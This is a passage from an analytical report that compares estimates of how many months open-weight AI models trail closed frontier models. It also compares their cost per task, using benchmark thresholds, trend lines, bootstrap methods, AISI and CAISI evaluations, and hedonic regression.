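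Because developers release models months apart, a small change in the threshold can change the measured lag by months. GPT-5 scores exactly 150, so the leader reached that threshold in August 2025 and the lag there is 8.0 months. At a threshold of 150.5, the leader would not have qualified until Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been 4.6 months. Averaging over many thresholds and many tests reduces this problem.

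### The 17-benchmark study

*How far behind are open models?* applies this procedure to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and obtains about 110 lags. Most of the thresholds are five percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several of them in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models are first at several thresholds of one benchmark, the paper counts the pair only once.

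The study puts open-weight models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the trend is more likely to be real. Restricting the study to Chinese open-weight models gives almost the same results from July 2024 onward and a larger gap before that.

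The size of the difference between public and private tests is less certain. The researchers found that only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, had a single independent evaluator running every model in a comparable way. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight score that first crossed a threshold came from public or self-reported sources, which could make the public lag too short. On some private tests, poor hosting of open-weight models or leaks to closed developers could make the lag too long. Both errors would widen the difference, so training for public tests probably accounts for less than the full gap of about four months.

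Missing scores can also distort the lag. If an important model was never tested on a benchmark, another model may wrongly appear to have reached a threshold first. For each threshold, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have changed the lag much, and they dropped the threshold if so. They overruled some of these judgements, always to keep a lag that would otherwise have been dropped.

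The study also counts every threshold that a new model is the first open-weight model to pass, including the low ones. For example, a reply to a reader's comment said that if DeepSeek V4 Pro had an official ARC-AGI-2 score similar to the 46% that CAISI measured, it would close gaps of about five months at the higher thresholds and eight or nine months at the lower ones. The average therefore measures how long gaps had been open when open-weight models closed them, which tends to be longer than the time since the leader first reached the new model's score.

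### Why record scores are too high

Matched dates depend on record scores, which tend to be too high because the highest of many noisy scores has usually benefited from luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The best of several private Arena scores tends to be too high for the same reason.

Measurement error inflates the best score on both sides, but more so on the side with more tested models. Suppose that ten closed models and three open-weight models all have a true ECI of 150, and that the errors have a standard deviation (their typical size) of 1.2 points, which is about right for recent models. On average, the best closed score will be 1.8 points too high and the best open-weight score 1.0 points too high. This gives the closed models a false lead of 0.8 points, or about three weeks if the frontier rises by 14 points a year.

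Real models differ in ability, so fewer of them compete for each record and the effect is usually smaller. But a single benchmark is noisier than the ECI. The 17-benchmark study doesn't correct for the winner's curse, and notes that this bias could favour closed models because benchmarks usually test more of them. Trend lines drawn through record scores have the same bias.

### The nearest models above and below

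Another way to date GLM-5.2's performance is to find the record-setting models that scored just below and just above it. Its score of 152.0 falls between those of GPT-5 Pro, which came out 8.3 months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 6.9 months earlier. The leader first publicly reached GLM-5.2's level with Gemini 3 Pro, so the backward-looking lag is 6.9 months. The 8.3-month figure allows for the possibility that the leader had an unreleased model of that level between the two releases. scaling01 used this procedure to date Kimi K3.

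This method needs only past dates, so censoring isn't a problem, but the result depends heavily on the timing of one or two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in April 2026, between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It was 5.0 months behind when it came out and 6.9 months behind by mid-June. GLM-5.2 then raised the open-weight record by a point, but the lag stayed at 6.9 months because the leader had passed both scores on the same day.

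Errors in the scores also affect the estimated lag. The 90% range for GLM-5.2's score runs from 150.2 to 154.0. The lag would be 8.3 months if its true score were at the bottom of that range and 6.1 months if it were at the top. The leader's scores are also uncertain, so the real range for the lag is wider.

AISI and CAISI use a looser version of this procedure. They look for an earlier American model that performs similarly, without giving a numerical rule for what counts as similar.

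AISI compared hacking ability on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

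AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's model therefore lags by at least seven months on this test, and AISI's overall figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

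For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6–10 months in its internal tests. The lag has probably shrunk, since the newer figures on the short tasks are all below 6 months. But those figures come from only two models, and AISI warns that they don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

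CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 and so estimated that it lagged by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. Both estimates convert scores into months the same way, so the difference comes from the tests. CAISI used several tests for which DeepSeek had published no results, and the model did worse on some of them.

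For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted one scale to 15 benchmarks across all subjects and another to hacking benchmarks alone. The model can be six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking because the two scales have different frontiers, and it closely matched Opus 4.6 on one and GPT-5.2 on the other.

### The distance between trend lines

An analyst can reduce the effect of single releases by fitting a straight line to all the leader's records, usually by *least squares*, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The lag is then the time between the date the line reached the trailer's score and the date the trailer reached it.

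Epoch AI's line for the leading models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year. It passes 152.0 on about 26 September 2025, which is 8.6 months before GLM-5.2 came out. The vertical distance leads to the same answer:

lag = score gap ÷ leader's yearly gain = 10.2 ÷ 14.2 = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The trend-line lag is longer than the 6.9 months from matched dates for two reasons. The line rises steadily while the actual frontier stays flat between releases, so the line usually reaches a given score before any model does. Gemini 3 Pro also scored about a point below the line when it came out.

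Unlike the first two procedures, the trend-line procedure gives smooth results. Between Kimi K2.6 in April and GLM-5.2 in June, the trend-line lag grew from 7.6 to 8.6 months, while the lag from matched dates jumped from 5.0 to 6.9. Random errors in single scores also partly cancel out. But the analyst has to assume that progress was steady and decide where the line should start. CAISI starts its lines for GLM-5.2 with o1, when frontier models began to reason before answering. It draws a band around each line to show which other straight lines would fit the data.

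The estimated lag depends heavily on the slope. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% range of 13 to 18. Dividing GLM-5.2's gap of 10.2 points by the ends of that range gives lags of 9.4 and 6.8 months.

If the trailer has its own trend line, the analyst can also estimate the forward-looking lag, which is the time the trailer needs to reach the leader's present score, by dividing the gap by the trailer's yearly gain. If the gap is 8 points, and the leader gains 14 points a year and the trailer 12, the backward-looking lag is 6.9 months and the forward-looking lag is 8.0 months. The forward-looking estimate avoids the problem of censored data only by assuming that the trailer's trend will continue.

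### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

In May 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that open-weight models had been four months behind since the start of the year. It used a procedure that takes errors in the scores into account:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, find the best open-weight model available.
2. Make many artificial versions of the benchmark data by drawing scores at random from the real data. Some scores appear more than once in each version and others not at all. These are *bootstrap samples*.
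3. Recalculate the ECI from each sample.
4. Compare the open-weight model with each earlier record holder, always within the same sample. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, the record holder isn't significantly better.
5. Find the most recent day on which the record holder wasn't significantly better, and count the days since then.
6. Average the results over all the days.

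Comparing the models within the same sample matters because some errors affect both. For instance, if a sample happens to contain many results that overstate recent models' abilities, both scores may rise together while the difference between them hardly changes.

The average score gap over the same period was 8 points. Depending on the rule, it gives quite different lags:

| Rule | Lag |
|---|---|
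| The open-weight model need only not be significantly worse | 4 months |
| The open-weight model's estimated score must be higher | 6 months |
| The score gap divided by a trend of 14 points a year | about 7 months |

The four-month figure counts a trailing model as having caught up unless the record holder is significantly better. A record holder can be better in 94% of the samples and still count as matched. Noisier data therefore produce a shorter lag. If Epoch AI had only a few benchmark results for each model, it could hardly ever show that one was significantly better, and the estimated lag would shrink towards zero even if no open-weight model had improved. The six-month figure doesn't have this bias, so it is the better central estimate. The four-month figure is better read as the shortest lag that the data reasonably allow.

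The trend-line calculation has its own margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% range for the score gap is 7 to 11 points, which corresponds to 6.0 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so by that comparison the lag would be longer than the trend line gives for 8 points.

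Under the 5% rule, a small change in the estimated chance that one model is better than another can change the lag by months. If the errors in different models' scores are independent, the published ranges imply roughly a 26% chance that GLM-5.2 is really better than Gemini 3 Pro and a 4% chance that it is better than GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro is therefore significantly better, and the lag, counted from the day before its release, is 6.2 months. If the 4% chance had been 5%, the lag would have been counted from the day before GPT-5.3 Codex's release and would have been only 4.3 months.

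This procedure handles a pause in releases better than matched dates do. The lag grows by a day for every day without a new open-weight record, so a trailing developer that stopped improving would fall further behind. The lag drops when a good enough model arrives, which gives a chart of it a sawtooth shape. An average over several months is more informative than a figure from the day of a big release, which will be unusually low.

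An earlier Epoch AI study of the United States and China also measured the gap day by day, but instead of bootstrap samples it used a simpler rule that treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is longer than the four months for open-weight models in 2026, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The different period explains some of the difference, and so does the stricter rule, since one ECI point corresponds to less than a month of progress at the recent pace.

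Revisions to the scores can also change past lags. The 14-month maximum is the time from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, a Chinese model first matched it. But in the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2, the best Chinese model of May 2024, is 1.6 points below GPT-4. The first Chinese model within one point of GPT-4 dates from June 2024, and the first to score higher dates from September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

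### When a month is worth more

Readers can't tell from a lag in months how much better the leader is unless they also know how fast the leader has been improving. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 3.5 points at the older pace and means about 8 points now, so a developer that has stayed seven months behind trails by more than twice as many points as before.

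Two open-weight Chinese models show how far the lag and the score gap can diverge:

| | DeepSeek-V2 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 7 May 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Time since the leader first had its score | 13.8 months | 6.9 months |
| Points behind the leader's best model | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| Leader's advantage in odds on WeirdML | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Leader's advantage in odds on ARC-AGI | 1.9 times | 9 times |

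The last two rows apply the ECI's formula to the two benchmarks described earlier. DeepSeek-V2 was twice as far behind in time, but less than a third as far behind in points. The best American models hardly improved for a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so an old model was still nearly as good as the best one.

The size and timing of the acceleration in progress are uncertain. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, most likely in April 2024. The 90% range for the increase is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the turning point could be anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Progress on METR's time horizon accelerated by less, 40%, and did so in October 2024.

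The pace of progress can also differ between subjects. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 46% of the hacking puzzles in CAISI's CTF-Archive, and GPT-5.5 solved 71% eleven weeks later. GLM-5.2 solved 39%. GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in hacking than overall, but its score gap to GPT-5.5 was much larger there than in science or mathematics. A network defender who heard only about the lag might wrongly conclude that hacking was where open-weight models trailed the frontier by the fewest points.

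### One model, many lags

The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, all in months, show how much the estimated lag depends on the tests and how much on how scores are converted to time.

| Source of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own claims | about 2 | 0.6–2.0 (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index, first closed model to match | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
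| AISI, simulated network | at least 7 | nearly 7 |
| CAISI, all subjects | about 8 | 6 |
| ECI, first leading model to match | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| ECI, trend line | 9.3 | 8.6 |

The Artificial Analysis row uses yaroslavvb's figures, and the ECI rows use the September 2026 scores. Switching from matched dates to a trend line adds one or two months. Switching from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI, while still looking for the first model to match, adds more than six months for DeepSeek's model and three and a half for GLM-5.2. So for these two models, the choice of tests mattered more than the choice of procedure. The choice of tests also affects whether the gap appears to have been closing, since between April and June the newest model's lag shrank on CAISI's scale and the ECI but grew on the Artificial Analysis index.

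More recent estimates are mostly in the upper half of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists two of its estimates from autumn 2026. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month gap there is a large difference in ability. In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index.

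The October figure is longer than the four months that AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in hacking. The tests differ, so comparing the two figures can't show that the lag grew. But one would expect the lag to grow after the leader makes a big jump. Mythos Preview was announced around six or seven months before mid-October. If open-weight models had only just reached the level of that time, their lag would have grown by a day for every day they needed to match the April models, even if they were improving as fast as before.

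## Comparing performance per dollar

A lag in months doesn't account for what the models cost to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro was between five and nine months behind on most of the measures above, but a company with a million routine documents to process may still have done better with it than with a stronger model. Finding out requires comparing costs at equal performance, and developers' advertised prices are a poor guide to those costs.

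### From token prices to cost per attempt

Developers charge one price for *input* tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for *output* tokens, which it writes, including its reasoning. The cost of one attempt at a task is

cost per attempt = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

List prices give only half of what this formula needs. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared list prices with the actual cost of running eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of 252 comparisons (22%), the model with the lower list price cost more. For example, a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $3.50 with Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 with GPT-5.2. Yet running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2, because Gemini 3 Flash used about 209 million reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used only 34 million.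 *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that a later version of the study found such reversals in about a third of 336 comparisons.

Caching complicates the bill further. An AI agent works in many short steps, and at each step its software sends the model the whole history again. Developers give a discount on this repeated, or *cached*, input, but some discounts are much larger than others. CAISI lists these prices per million tokens for the two models in its cost comparison:

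| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Suppose a task takes a million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. If none of the input is cached, DeepSeek's model costs $1.81 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.84. If 95% of the input is cached, DeepSeek's model costs $0.17 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.20. DeepSeek's model goes from more than twice as expensive as GPT-5.4 mini to 14% cheaper, even though the prices and the number of tokens are the same.

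Token prices can also exaggerate a real difference in cost. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at 2.5 times the per-token price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra used fewer tokens than Sol, so it cost only about 60% more per task on the company's general index and about 15% more on its coding index.

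### Cost per solved task

A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divide by the success rate:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model with a 25% chance of solving a task needs four attempts on average. A model that costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.11 per solved task. One that costs $0.30 and succeeds 30% of the time costs $1.00, so the weaker model is slightly cheaper. This comparison holds only if the user can tell when an attempt has succeeded and each attempt is independent of the last.

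Automatic tests can check some software almost for free, but a person has to read a legal memo to check it. The weaker model needs more attempts per solved task, so it also needs more checks. At five cents per check, both models cost $1.17 per solved task, but at a dollar per check, the stronger model costs $2.22 and the weaker one $4.33.

Attempts are often not independent, because a model tends to get stuck on the same tasks repeatedly. Suppose a model costs $1.00 per attempt and has a 90% chance of solving one task and a 10% chance of solving another. Dividing the cost per attempt by the average success rate of 50% gives $2.00 per solved task. But the expected costs of solving the two tasks are $1.11 and $10.00, which average $5.56. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the cost of each problem separately before averaging.

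If a model can't solve a task at all, its cost per solved task is infinite. In the experiments for *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5, which both have low token prices, solved none of 30 tasks in a computer terminal. They might still be able to solve such tasks occasionally, since a model with a 10% chance on each task would fail all 30 about 4% of the time, but these results can't provide a useful estimate of their cost per solved task.

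Success rates matter a lot when comparing costs on the hardest tasks. On the simulated company network described earlier, UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. To be cheaper per completed attack than the best of them, Kimi K3 would have to cost less than a seventh as much per run. One success in ten runs gives only a very rough estimate of Kimi K3's success rate, so the true break-even point could be far from a seventh.

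Most published figures don't give the cost per solved task. Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of Models* page defines its figure as the average cost per task in the company's index, and failed tasks count as much as successful ones. Dividing that cost by the index score doesn't give the cost per solved task, because the index includes chess-style ratings as well as success rates. The dollar figures also leave out time. On one of the company's office-work tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 took 56 minutes per task, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5.

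### Cost–performance frontiers

A *cost–performance frontier* shows the best score available at each level of cost. To draw one, an analyst plots every model's score against its cost, then removes each model for which another model scores at least as high at the same or lower cost. The remaining points form a staircase that rises to the right.

Here are five models from summer 2026, with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index (version 4.1) and their cost per task. Most of the figures come from the company's report on Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis (2026), and the rest from its June announcement of the new version:

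| Model | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier of these five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 | no, Kimi K3 is cheaper and scores higher |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 | yes |

The chart gives a score gap for any fixed budget. With no limit on cost, Anthropic leads Moonshot by three points. With a limit of $2.00 per task, Moonshot leads by one point, and with a limit of $1.00, neither Anthropic model is affordable. If OpenAI is included, the US regains the lead over China once the budget reaches $1.04, the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher than Kimi K3. A full chart would also include small models and lower reasoning settings. GPT-6 Astra alone covers part of the later frontier, from $0.82 per task at its lowest setting to $3.26 at its highest.

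Frontiers from different dates also give the lag at a fixed price, which is the time between the leader and the trailer first offering a given score for no more than that price. The lag is negative if the trailer got there first. A closed model had reached 51 on this index by early March 2026. At the end of July, DeepSeek released a new version of its smaller model, V4 Flash, which scored 50 at about $0.028 per task. Simon Willison, a software developer, points to a chart where it is alone at the cheap end of the frontier and models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. DeepSeek reached this level of performance about five months after the closed model, but was the first to offer it for about three cents per task.

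A developer can trail on capability and lead on performance per dollar because the leader's best model is usually large and reasons at length, while a trailing developer can focus on making known abilities cheap. Open-weight developers also have less room to charge a premium, since any company with the hardware can sell access to their models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) found open-weight models on most of the low- and middle-cost part of the frontier for GPQA Diamond and mainly closed models at the top.

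The advantage isn't guaranteed. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 and $15 for Kimi K3. K3's price was still half the $30 that PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) lists for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its cost per task was only 10% lower.

A comparison can limit hardware instead of spending. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the overall frontier.

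### Why CAISI and AISI found such different savings

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than a similar American model, while AISI found it about 98% cheaper on hacking tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from which American model each institute chose as its comparison.

CAISI began with all the American models, then removed those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison is demanding because it sets DeepSeek against a small, cheap American model rather than an old flagship. But the filter uses price per token, a measure that Chen and colleagues found unreliable. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the list price of Gemini 3.1 Pro but cost a third less to run. CAISI may therefore have excluded an American model that was expensive per token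 but cheap per task.

AISI instead used the closed models that performed most like each open-weight model on its short hacking tasks:

| | Cost of a network run of 100 million tokens | Cost per short task that both models solve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

Each run cost is the price of the same number of tokens, but DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the network as the others, so the run costs are not for equal performance. The costs per task are better matched on performance, and Opus 4.5 costs 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek's model.

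That ratio is still a poor guide for buyers, because they can choose models other than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek's model both scored 32% on CAISI's hacking puzzles, so a buyer with similar tasks could get about the same performance from an American model that is much cheaper than Opus 4.5. AISI's comparison shows how much cheaper a level of ability has become since a frontier model first had it, while CAISI's is closer to showing how much a customer saves today by using DeepSeek.

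The two institutes also used different prices for DeepSeek. CAISI used the full price. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) reports that the company made a temporary 75% cut permanent in May 2026. AISI must have used the reduced price, because 100 million tokens would cost $1.45 at CAISI's rate for cached input alone. At the reduced price, DeepSeek's model would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven of CAISI's benchmarks. At the full price, AISI's ratio of 45 would have been about 11.

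### What a matched comparison leaves out

Both institutes compared cost per task only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from looking cheap merely because it gives up early on hard tasks. The method resembles what price statisticians call a *matched-model* comparison, such as comparing the price of the same television in two shops or two different years.

The restriction also removes the money each model spends on failures, and everything that only one of the models can do. In an invented test, 50 of 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard:

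| | Leader | Trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 50 | 50 |
| Cost per easy task | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Hard tasks solved | 40 | 0 |
| Cost per hard task, solved or not | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Total cost | $125 | $60 |
| Cost per solved task | $1.39 | $1.20 |

The trailer's model is 60% cheaper on the tasks that both models solve, but only 14% cheaper when failed attempts are included. A user who tries it on every task and passes its failures to the leader's model will spend $160 to solve 90 tasks, compared with $125 for using the leader's model from the start. The trailer's model saves money here only if the user can recognise the easy tasks in advance. Sending those to the trailer's model and the rest to the leader's costs $110.

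The 40 hard tasks that only the leader solves are an example of the *new-goods problem* in economics. A new product has no earlier price, so a matched comparison can't include it. The first mobile phones changed what people could buy, but an index that compared only goods sold in both years would have left this change out. Economists sometimes estimate the product's *reservation price*, the price at which nobody would have bought it. The new product then counts as a price drop from the reservation price to the price people now pay.

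Real AI comparisons include such goods. For example, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious browser attacks, so those attacks have no matched price, however cheap the model's tokens are.

Erol and colleagues solve this by capping the cost of each problem at their estimate of what a human expert would charge. They assume that the user pays the expert whenever that is cheaper than using a model. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. On two-digit addition, where both succeed, Llama was over 20 times cheaper. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the method works equally well for newer ones.

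If an expert charged $50 for each unsolved task in the invented test, finishing all 100 tasks would cost $625 with the leader's model and $2,560 with the trailer's. These totals depend heavily on the expert's fee, and for some tasks no expert could do the work in time at any price. But leaving out unsolved tasks, as a matched comparison does, in effect treats them as worth nothing.

### How fast a given level of performance gets cheaper

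Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reached each of several scores on six benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023, at an average price of $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 scored higher at $0.12 per million tokens. The trend through all the models in between is a 40-fold price drop per year. Across the benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. The fastest drops came in the final year of data, which ended in February 2025.

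Those are token prices, so they don't account for the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied prices by the tokens each model used to get the cost of running a whole benchmark, and studied how that cost changed between April 2024 and November 2025. As in a hedonic regression, they modeled cost as a function of both performance and date. Among models that were the best value when they came out, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). They had too few models to say much about software. Cost fell much faster for high scores, about 31-fold a year in the top group on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold in the bottom one.

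They also estimated why prices fell. Competition should keep the prices of open-weight models close to the cost of running them, so the fall in those prices mostly reflects cheaper hardware and better methods. Dividing out the hardware trend leaves the methods, and comparing open-weight models with all models gives a rough figure for shrinking profit margins. The factors multiply to give the total:

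| Yearly fall in cost due to | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition and other causes | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The hardware figure still looks about right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. The estimate for methods is less certain, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still relies on the methods estimate and treats Epoch AI's larger figures as the result of several causes combined.

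A trailing developer's low prices may partly reflect this trend, because its models are newer than the ones they match. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a model should be 1.7 to 2.2 times cheaper than an equally good one released four months earlier. On AISI's tasks, GLM-5.2 was 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, which was four months older, so most of its advantage could come from the industry's general progress rather than any special efficiency at Z.ai. General progress can't explain most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's advantage, because five months of it would make a model only 2.0 to 2.6 times cheaper, and V4 Pro was 11 times cheaper even at DeepSeek's full price. These trends come from science and mathematics tests, so they may not apply well to hacking.

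A given level of performance gets cheaper over time, but the best available performance gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress among the best-value models disappeared when they held cost constant. A leader that gets ahead by spending more on each answer will therefore have a larger lead on a chart that ignores cost than at a fixed budget.

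### List prices, subsidies and the cost of serving

All these comparisons use list prices, which developers can change at any time. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after launching it. The cost of running the model is unlikely to have fallen that much in three weeks. OpenAI more likely accepted a smaller profit, or a loss, to keep customers during that summer's price war. Prices can also rise. DeepSeek's 75% cut brought V4 Pro's output price below $1 per million tokens, but *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) lists the August version at $3.96, more than the original full price.

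A low price may mean that a developer runs its models efficiently, or that it is *subsidising* them by charging less than they cost to serve. DeepSeek didn't say whether its price cut was due to a better supply of Huawei's chips. The reason needn't matter to a customer choosing a model for next month, but it does matter when judging which country can supply AI more cheaply for years, because investors or a government may stop paying for a subsidy.

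The *serving cost*, the cost of hardware and electricity per token, is harder to find. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* estimates $0.12 to $0.30 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chips, depending on how quickly each user gets an answer. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million for cached input, $3 for new input and $15 for output. If the estimate averages over all tokens and 95% of them are cached input, 4% new input and 1% output, Moonshot takes in about $0.56 per million, roughly two to five times the serving cost. If the estimate covers only output tokens, the output price is at least 50 times the serving cost. Neither calculation includes the cost of training the model or of idle chips.

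For open-weight models, the prices of competing hosts give a better idea of the serving cost, because a host that didn't train the model has little reason to sell access at a loss for long. AISI ran the open-weight models it tested through such hosts but reported the developers' list prices, and it warns that real computing costs may differ. The serving cost is the relevant one for attackers who download a model and run it on their own machines.

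## Adjusting prices and dates for quality by regression

CAISI and AISI each compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs with those of a single American model, and their results differed largely because they picked different models. An analyst can avoid relying on a single comparison model by using prices from the whole market to estimate how much an extra point of quality usually costs. The analyst can then compare the trailing model's price with the usual price of a model that good. Economists do this with *hedonic regression*, which fits a formula to data to relate a product's price to its measured characteristics. The same technique can estimate a lag if dates are used instead of prices.

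### From cars to AI models

Court (1939) and Griliches (1961) pioneered the method on car prices, according to *Using Machine Learning to Construct Hedonic Price Indices* (Cafarella, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023). Economists later applied it to computers, using characteristics such as clock speed, memory and disk space. By the 2010s they were measuring processor quality with benchmark scores, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026).

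A matched-model index follows the price of the same product over time, so it misses improvements that arrive in new products. This matters even for groceries. Cafarella and colleagues estimate that US food prices rose 5.9% between the end of 2006 and the end of 2015 by a matched-model index, but only 2.8% after hedonic adjustment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses hedonic regression for smartphones, but the method covers only about 7.5% of the goods in the US consumer price index.

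The problem is worse for AI. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most closed models keep their launch price while they are on sale, and that a new version often costs about the same as the one it replaces. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly identical prices. A matched-model index would show almost no change, although customers got a better model for the same money.

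### The price equation

A hedonic regression for comparing two developers over time looks like this:

ln(price) = a + b × quality + d × developer + time effects

ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into differences. Quality is a score, such as the ECI, and b is the increase in ln(price) for each extra point. "Developer" is 1 for the trailer's models and 0 for the leader's, so d is the difference in ln(price) between the two at equal quality. The time effects are one number for each month, which shows how far prices had moved since the first month at constant quality. The constant a sets the overall level. All these numbers are estimated by least squares.

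The *time-dummy* version puts every month into one regression with a single value of b. If the only other terms are quality and the time effects, then

change in time effect = change in average ln(price) − b × change in average quality

Suppose b is 0.10. In January a developer sells one model, which scores 140 and costs $10. By December it has replaced this with a model that scores 150 and also costs $10. The average price hasn't changed and average quality has risen by 10 points, so the time effect is −1.0. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 63%, since e⁻¹ is 0.37.

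The *imputation* version fits a separate regression to each month and uses it to estimate prices for models that weren't on sale. January's regression implies that a model scoring 150 would have cost $27 then, compared with $10 in December, which is again a fall of 63%. The BLS television example works the same way. Imputation lets the value of quality change from month to month, but it needs enough models in each month for a reliable estimate.

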